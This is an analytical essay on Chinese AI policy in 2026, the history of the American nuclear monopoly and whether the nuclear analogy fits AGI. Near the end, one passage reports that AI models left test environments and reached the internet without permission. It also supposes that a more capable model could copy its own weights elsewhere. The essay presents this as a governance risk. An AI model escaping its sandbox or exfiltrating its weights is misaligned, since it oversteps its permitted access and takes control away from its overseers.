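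State money played a larger part in DeepSeek's second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn at a valuation of 615.5 billion. State-linked investors, including China Telecom and China Mobile, supplied 27 percent of it, against 2 percent of the first, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. That bought them a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek, a smaller share than the US government owns of Intel, and their shares carry no votes. Liang, the founder, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round and still controls the company, which is one of the Chinese labs most openly committed to AGI. He told investors that AGI research comes before short-term profit and that he plans to keep building open-source models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

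### State institutes

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), claims that China already has at least two national AGI programmes and calls for several Manhattan-style programmes in the United States. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does basic research and trains researchers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) aims to build safe and controllable AGI and draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience.

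Both institutes are real and open about their ambition. But the memo relies mainly on their own websites as evidence of their role and gives no figures for their budgets or computing power. BIGAI also has a different emphasis from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which train ever larger language models. Companies developed all four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

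The five-year plan would shift more research to companies. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to DigiChina, explains that much of China's research happens in state universities and institutes, whose discoveries often fail to reach the market. In response, officials promise leading companies more control over technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects. The government would have little reason to do this if it were preparing to take over the labs.

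### Compute and chips

The plan also calls for a National Unified Computing Power Network, which would pool capacity across the country and send work to data centres with spare chips. Chinese labs have much less compute than American ones, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the network as a way to get more out of existing hardware. It could also let officials see who has which chips and give them some say over how companies use them.

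A network of scattered data centres would help a future state project only up to a point, because it can handle many separate jobs but a frontier training run generally needs thousands of closely connected chips. The plan's proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters matters more for AGI. But officials also promise cheaper compute for small and medium-sized firms, which is hard to reconcile with reserving it for one lab.

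The state pushes firms to use Chinese chips mostly through prices. The Finance Ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese processors. Charles Sun of Yale argues in DigiChina that the state makes its preferred choice the cheapest rather than ordering firms to build particular models or adopt particular chips. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because large public contracts effectively require this. The policy makes the labs less dependent on Nvidia, but it could slow them down if the Chinese chips are worse.

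### Staff and the Party

Chinese company law requires firms to support the activities of Communist Party branches. In state-owned companies, the Party organisation takes part in major decisions. In private companies, the Party's constitution gives the Party organisation a narrower role, which includes guiding the firm to follow the law and Party policy. A branch at DeepSeek, which is private, therefore has no formal vote on which model to train.

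Officials can also influence a company without a Party branch inside it. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. Executives who remember that episode will probably take an official's suggestion seriously.

The Chinese state has tightened its control over AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Governments usually reserve such restrictions for people with access to state secrets. The travel limits keep knowledge in the country and would make it easier to make the work secret later, but the researchers still work for competing employers.

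### Open weights and the October 2026 draft

Many Chinese labs publish their model weights, which a would-be monopolist would keep secret. Anyone with enough chips, including an American competitor or a foreign army, can download a DeepSeek model, change it and run it, and no government can recall the copies. Chinese start-ups can also build on their rivals' work. However, the labs generally keep their training data and code to themselves, so outsiders get the finished model but not everything needed to reproduce it.

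The labs have their own reasons for doing this. Free models attract users, and Sun describes giving them away as a rational strategy for a firm that is short of compute and wants to compete on efficiency. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, also began releasing weights. The government has encouraged the practice, and its 2026 work report promised support for open-source AI communities.

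That policy began to shift in the summer of 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests, which are listed in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

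| Test for needing a licence | Chinese models covered in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released; the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four |
| World top 10 on some measure, such as performance or use | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The draft exempts technology that is already public. For new releases, officials have said that an "automatic authorisation" might be available, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). If they grant it freely, labs could go on publishing much as before, but the government would be able to refuse a release. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases without doing so now.

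The draft would still let foreigners use the restricted models through websites and cloud services, whereas the American letter of June 2026 barred them from using two Anthropic models at all. But running a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would require a licence. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, that could hurt Chinese labs that rent foreign data centres to get Nvidia's best chips, and some have asked whether they may still train there.

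The rules also cover takeovers. Chinese authorities had already forced Meta to undo its $2 billion-plus purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any deal that would put one of the listed technologies under foreign control. The rest of the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared, though a source told Reuters to expect adoption by the end of the year.

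Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, as Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft may not be the main reason for Alibaba's choice, since a company also earns more from a model that customers can't download. Anthropic was already describing a move by Chinese labs towards closed models in May, five months before the draft. Even a complete ban on exporting weights would shut out only foreigners, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and the others could go on competing at home.

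### Is China racing to build AGI?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that Chinese labs are under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party, which already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. It adds that the Chinese military buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a private Chinese lab reached AGI, the Party could presumably demand it. That is a good reason to care which country reaches AGI first, but it isn't evidence that the Party is running an AGI project. Anthropic itself credits the labs' progress to talented staff, gaps in American export controls and the copying of American models' abilities.

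Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the 2026 plan puts broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. A March 2026 staff paper of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reaches the same conclusion and describes a China organised around open development and rapid deployment, although the commission had asked Congress in 2024 for a Manhattan-style race to AGI.

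Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point out that American labs cite the Chinese threat when they lobby to build new energy infrastructure, gain access to copyrighted data and remove state regulation. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Special Competitive Studies Project used it to argue for new government programmes. None of this makes them wrong, and chip controls could make sense even if China has no state project. Chinese state media, meanwhile, have an incentive to make the country's intentions look harmless.

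The evidence better supports the view that, as of 2026, China favours diffusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the travel limits and the export draft, but those measures restrict what leaves China and do not organise a single project inside it. The claim that Beijing could start one quickly is harder to dismiss. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina that China's hierarchical system can align legislation, approvals and local experiments faster than a democracy can once leaders decide that a sector is strategic. Her example is robotaxis, which operate in more than 20 Chinese cities. China could also merge AI labs with fewer legal obstacles than the United States, where the president would need a new statute and money for compensation. Beijing would still have to combine rival teams and scattered chips without losing months of work.

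### Signs of a closed state project

The clearest sign that China was concentrating AGI development in one project would be a transfer of chips. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent gave up large parts of their computing power to one cluster, or if the state sent most new Huawei chips to one developer, China would be sacrificing a lot to concentrate development. Another sign would be researchers from competing labs moving to a single employer and ceasing to publish. A rule requiring Chinese companies to get permission to train a large model at home would also be a sign, because the October draft covers only exports.

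Other developments would be weaker evidence of state control. Officials could talk about AGI more often without funding it, and state investors could buy more DeepSeek shares without gaining voting rights. A single lab might stop releasing weights to protect its revenue. It would be stronger evidence if all the leading labs stopped at about the same time, including DeepSeek, whose founder has promised to stay open.

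Continued open releases would not rule out a secret project, since a lab could publish one model and give the state a stronger one. The computing power would be harder to hide. A frontier training run needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and because advanced chips are scarce in China, other labs would probably notice if their own deliveries stopped.

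## Why did the American nuclear monopoly last only four years?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how AI governance researchers often look back to this period, although the two technologies differ in important ways. The American government hid the work from most of its own officials, bought up foreign uranium and stopped sharing nuclear research with its closest ally, Britain, but the Soviet Union still built a bomb in about the same time as the United States had.

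### Building the bomb in secret

On 9 October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible and what it would cost. The Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. By June 1944 it had 125,310 workers. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that, because of high staff turnover, about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, roughly one American in 250.

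The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, a little under 1 percent of US spending on the war. According to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), about 80 percent went on plants for making the explosive material and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's team designed the bomb. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is useless in a bomb, so the plants had to separate out the rest or make plutonium in reactors. Physicists in many countries already understood the basic science but lacked the factories, which a determined enough government could build.

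Few workers in the American factories knew what the factories were for. In 1945, *Life* magazine estimated that no more than "a few dozen" people in the country understood the whole project, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* Congress knew little more. Officials first paid for the work with money Congress had approved for other things. By 1944 they needed too much for that, so they told seven or eight legislators about the project and asked for $800 million. The legislators hid the money in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who searched the records, says she found no sign that anyone questioned the item in the floor debates. Albert Engel, a congressman who toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, repeatedly asked to visit the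 project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the Army kept refusing without telling him why.

Soviet intelligence had been collecting information on the Manhattan Project for years by the time Harry Truman learned its purpose, when he became president after Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Roosevelt had briefed the previous vice president, Henry Wallace, in 1941, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), but he did not brief Truman. As a senator investigating wasteful military spending, Truman had become suspicious of the project, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson had asked him to trust the department.

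### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Britain started a bomb programme before the United States, but it could not afford the factories in wartime and merged its work into the American programme. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or share information about it with third parties only if both agreed. Prime Minister Winston Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial benefits beyond what the American president thought fair. Canada got a seat on the joint committee that ran the arrangement.

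The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating shared control before anyone used the bomb. They rejected the idea in September 1944. Their note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, also called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb.

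Groves also tried to control the world's uranium. In 1944 he set up the Combined Development Trust with the British to buy it up, partly to supply his own project and partly to keep ore from the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Museum. His staff read tens of thousands of documents to locate deposits. The richest was in the Belgian Congo, and the United States sent spies there to guard the supply, according to The Conversation. As Germany collapsed, Groves's agents removed more than 1,000 tons of ore from a part of the country that the Soviet army was about to occupy.

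In December 1945 Groves reported that the governments in the Combined Development Trust controlled 97 percent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. But his letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), also explained why this would not last. Complete control was impossible because, over ten years or more, a country that ignored cost could mine large low-grade deposits, 65 percent of which were in Russia and Argentina. Groves called Russian resources "far inferior" and thought Moscow could not use them unless it completely disregarded the expense, which Stalin was willing to do.

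Congress then turned the wartime monopoly into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. The government took title to privately owned material and revoked patents on bomb-making, compensating the owners of both. Nobody could transfer uranium ore without a licence. Private laboratories could still do research with small quantities of fissionable material, which the commission had to supply, so the monopoly covered production and weapons more than science.

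The Act automatically made information about weapon design secret, along with information about producing fissionable material and using it for power. It called all of this "restricted data", and the commission could release whatever it judged harmless. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, this was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. Anyone who disclosed the data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act also barred any exchange of information with other nations, including Britain and Canada, about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

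### Why the plans for shared control failed

While Congress debated the Act, the Truman administration was offering to give up the monopoly. Its most detailed plan was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, much of which Oppenheimer drafted. He and his colleagues thought that inspectors alone could never catch every violation, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country that started its own enrichment plant would be openly breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no one country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

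The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into an official American proposal and presented it to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He added penalties, which, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the report had left out because its drafters didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The control system also had to be working, with its penalties in place, before the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

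Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then pass laws within six months to punish violations. His plan kept the veto. In July he told the commission that the Americans had "greatly exaggerated" the importance of inspection.

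Each government refused to take the risky step first. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check what the others were building, at a time when American forces in Europe were too small to stop a Soviet invasion. Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States kept its bombs. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked out after the survey having given up very little. Henry Wallace, by then the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

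A better order of steps might not have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given foreigners extensive access to Soviet territory, which Stalin saw as a danger in itself. He made a small concession that autumn by approving a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The commission adopted Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect because Moscow still had its veto in the Council. Papers from Stalin's archive, discussed in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), show that Stalin followed the talks closely while his scientists worked on the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin expected Truman to keep his too. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that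 American officials had also lost interest by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin had started a small bomb programme during the war under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme that had priority for the country's resources. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on it, which would be a similar share of the population as in the American project. Many were prisoners. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms, although the Soviet economy was much smaller and the war had wrecked much of it.

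Spies gave the Soviet programme a working bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American there, both passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The American government also helped unintentionally by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project, six days after Hiroshima. Groves supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Russians. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The report's first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had shut down the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Groves had the passage cut from the second edition, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two.

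The Soviet Union got uranium and some expertise from Germany. In 1945 a Soviet search team found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide there. In a letter that December, Groves put the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons, so the Soviet Union already had roughly enough to begin. Kurchatov reportedly thought the find had saved a year. German specialists who went to the Soviet Union, not all of them freely, helped refine uranium and separate its isotopes. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl and his team worked out how to produce pure uranium metal on an industrial scale. Mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia later provided the ore that Groves had thought Stalin could not get.

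Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb without the stolen information. Two of them discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and Kurchatov's team had a reactor running by December 1946. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was lighter than its copy of the American one and about twice as powerful. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviets one to two years, and Holloway gives a similar estimate in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The German uranium saved some of the same time, so the two savings can't simply be added together. Perfect security at Los Alamos might have extended the monopoly to five or six years.

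Some Americans had predicted the length of the monopoly quite well. In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, Bush and the chemist James Conant warned Stimson that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They assumed that other countries had capable scientists and would make the effort. Groves thought the Soviet Union might take up to 20 years to build a bomb. He wrote in 1948 that it lacked the precision industry and skilled people, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile.

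The CIA was closer than Groves, but still wrong. In July 1948 its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most likely. The agency last repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, according to a history published by the CIA. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Soviet security was extremely tight, and the analysts were too absorbed by Soviet intentions in general to pay the bomb much attention. On 9 September the head of the CIA told Truman that aircraft had picked up unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific.

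Truman responded by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but the American lead in that weapon was also short. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later (Wilson Center, *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*). The Soviet Union did not match the full American design until November 1955.

### Why Britain built its own bomb

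Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb, tested its own three years after the Soviet Union. In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee asked for help in building reactors to produce plutonium, but Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. State Department official R. Gordon Arneson writes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the Americans were also uneasy about such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The 1946 Act then legally required the United States to refuse. When Congress passed the Act, most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement.

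Britain could still bargain with uranium, because from July 1946 it received half of the new ore. Its stocks grew far beyond its needs while the American plants ran short. In January 1948 the two governments made a new deal that gave the United States most of the ore and let Britain exchange information in nine agreed areas. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to refuse consent to the use of the bomb. Arneson concedes that the Americans still shared less than Britain wanted. Congress relaxed the rules slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the United States to share certain restricted data with other nations.

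In January 1947, Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the work, and Britain tested its first device off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Britain was already planning plutonium reactors before the Act passed, but the American cut-off made independence look more urgent to ministers, who did not want to rely on an ally that had broken its word. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States changed its law and began sharing weapons information again. By then the exclusion had caused Britain years of extra work without preventing anything. Canada faced the same ban and chose to build reactors for research and power, so being cut off did not by itself push a country towards the bomb.

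### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly was much weaker than it sounded, because the United States had few bombs to use. These are the declassified figures.

| Year | American bombs | Main test of their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Talks with the Soviet Union on post-war Europe |
| 1946 | 9 | Baruch Plan; Soviet troops in Iran |
| 1947 | 13 | Start of American aid to Greece and Turkey |
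| 1948 | 50 | Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | Blockade ends; Soviet test |

When the Atomic Energy Commission briefed Truman in April 1947, none of the American atomic bombs was assembled, and he was shocked at how few there were. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. A military committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, using most of the available bombs, would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

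Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing. Byrnes accepted a proposal for international control soon afterwards, partly because the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman later claimed that his ultimatum had made Stalin withdraw troops from Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of one.

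The Berlin blockade was a harder test. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin continued the blockade for another ten months and ended it only after an Anglo-American airlift had proved able to supply the city. The monopoly had not stopped him from starting a serious crisis, but fear of an atomic war may be one reason his forces never shot down the transport aircraft they harassed.

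Historians disagree about how much leverage the bomb gave the United States. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman used it on Japan partly to strengthen his position against Moscow, but even if he did, it may not have worked. Holloway thinks the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. Others see a larger effect. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that American leaders acted more cautiously after 1949 and more boldly again once their arsenal had grown in the early 1950s. Some Soviet evidence also supports this view. When Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, he reportedly said that the new Soviet bomb made American intervention less likely, which would mean the monopoly had restrained him.

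The monopoly's clearest benefit was financial. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and relied on the bomb to make up for the troops it no longer had in Europe.

### The debate over preventive war

The United States could have attacked the Soviet bomb programme to prolong its monopoly. Groves came close to recommending this in January 1946, when he wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, favoured attacking sooner rather than later.

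Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. The Air Force had too few bombs to be sure of winning and did not know where all the Soviet plants were. Estimates that put the Soviet bomb years away also made the decision seem less urgent. NSC 68, a major strategy review in April 1950, rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds. That August the secretary of the Navy publicly called for a war to compel peace, and soon afterwards a general told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week. The administration disowned the secretary's remarks and suspended the general. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

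The United States again considered stopping a rival's programme when China was close to a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. According to William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who published the declassified record in 2000, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. An attack would also only have delayed the programme, because China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers chose to let the test go ahead, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about attacking China's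 nuclear sites, but they did not attack either.

Neither superpower thought stopping a rival from getting the bomb was worth a major war, even when the rival was much weaker. American leaders in 1963 could at least believe that their far larger arsenal would deter China. A government that believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it would have less reason to hold back from attacking.

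### Exclusion by treaty

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union now both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons, and they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian plants.

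In return, the treaty affirms the excluded countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to share it and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States also promised to defend many of its allies, which reduced their need for a bomb of their own. When such offers were not enough, Washington applied pressure, as it did to South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

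Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. With the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, that made nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not kept their promise to disarm, but in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

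## How far do nuclear weapons and earlier technology monopolies resemble AGI?

Nuclear weapons have become the usual comparison for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the same comparison throughout government speeches, policy debates and the press. If AGI were like the bomb, a monopoly on it might last only a few years. But the two differ in many ways, some of which would help a monopolist.

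### AGI and the bomb compared

Frontier AI models need advanced chips, much as nuclear bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that chips are a poor equivalent of plutonium. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even so, smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn think Chinese firms could eventually make advanced chips themselves, and that better algorithms could reduce the number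 needed.

At first, chips would be easier to control than uranium was, because low-grade uranium ore is widespread, whereas no country can yet make the best chips alone. But the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb stays nearly constant, while the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. A determined state can link many weaker chips and pay for the extra electricity, much as Stalin mined poor ore regardless of cost. Hendrycks and his colleagues mention a control that uranium never allowed, in which a chip's built-in software checks its location and shuts it down in the wrong country, though they admit that this would only reduce smuggling.

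Nuclear weapons resemble AGI least in how hard they are to copy. After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to build mines, reactors and factories, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run them. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

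Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that any American lab could keep its secrets from another superpower. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and warn that removing them would send that talent abroad. This conclusion supports their case against a bid for monopoly, but the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project's security, also expects key ideas to leak even from a lab as well guarded as Los Alamos. The secrets behind an AGI monopoly would therefore be much harder to keep than those of the bomb were.

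Civilian demand would make exclusion harder too. Hardly anyone outside the government had a use for plutonium in 1946, so Congress could nationalise it without ruining an industry. Companies already use AI for many kinds of work, and a government that withheld AGI from the public would give up a huge income and anger its own voters. If it let people use AGI, rivals could train their own models on the outputs. But the monopolist could sell access over the internet while keeping the weights to itself. It could then reward friendly countries, and cut them off within minutes if they stopped being friendly.

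The American government also understood the science behind the bomb, as Mint notes, whereas private companies hold most of the expertise in AI. This difference matters less because companies did much of the work on the bomb too. DuPont built the Hanford reactors, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. But the Army hired these companies before they had a bomb business to protect, while AI companies already compete with one another and employ people who could leave. Private expertise makes it harder to start an AGI monopoly, but may not make it harder to keep one.

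The first atomic test proved that the United States had a bomb, but no test could prove that a country has AGI, because models improve by degrees and people define AGI differently. Horowitz and Kahn call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary, since even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They think the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The economist Jason Furman doubts that the AI race has a finish line. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster, even though most drivers have no use for 500 miles an hour. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough.

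The lack of a finish line would help a monopolist in one way. The Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly with a copy of a 1945 bomb, but a rival that copied last year's AI model would still be a year behind. But the monopolist would have to stay ahead and could never be sure that it had won. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be binary if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they regard it as an unproven idea.

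Nuclear and AI projects also differ in what rivals can detect. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, as the United States did in 1949. They can easily see an AI project's data centres being built, but not whether the project has succeeded. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) with a photograph of Amazon's 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it. Inspectors could find and monitor either one, but satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and chips give off no radiation. A monopolist would probably notice a rival's large project early but might not know when it had succeeded. The rival would also know where the monopolist's data centres were, which could make them targets.

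Finally, AI models can act by themselves, unlike bombs. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to Minval Politika's translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy. These incidents did no large-scale damage. But a more capable model might copy its own weights to someone else's computers, and the technology would then leak without a spy. The same abilities could help the monopolist guard its secrets and speed up its research, and nuclear history offers no evidence about which effect would be larger.

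### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear non-proliferation, thinks the nuclear analogy is misguiding AI policy. She examines three parts of it that she believes other writers have neglected: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

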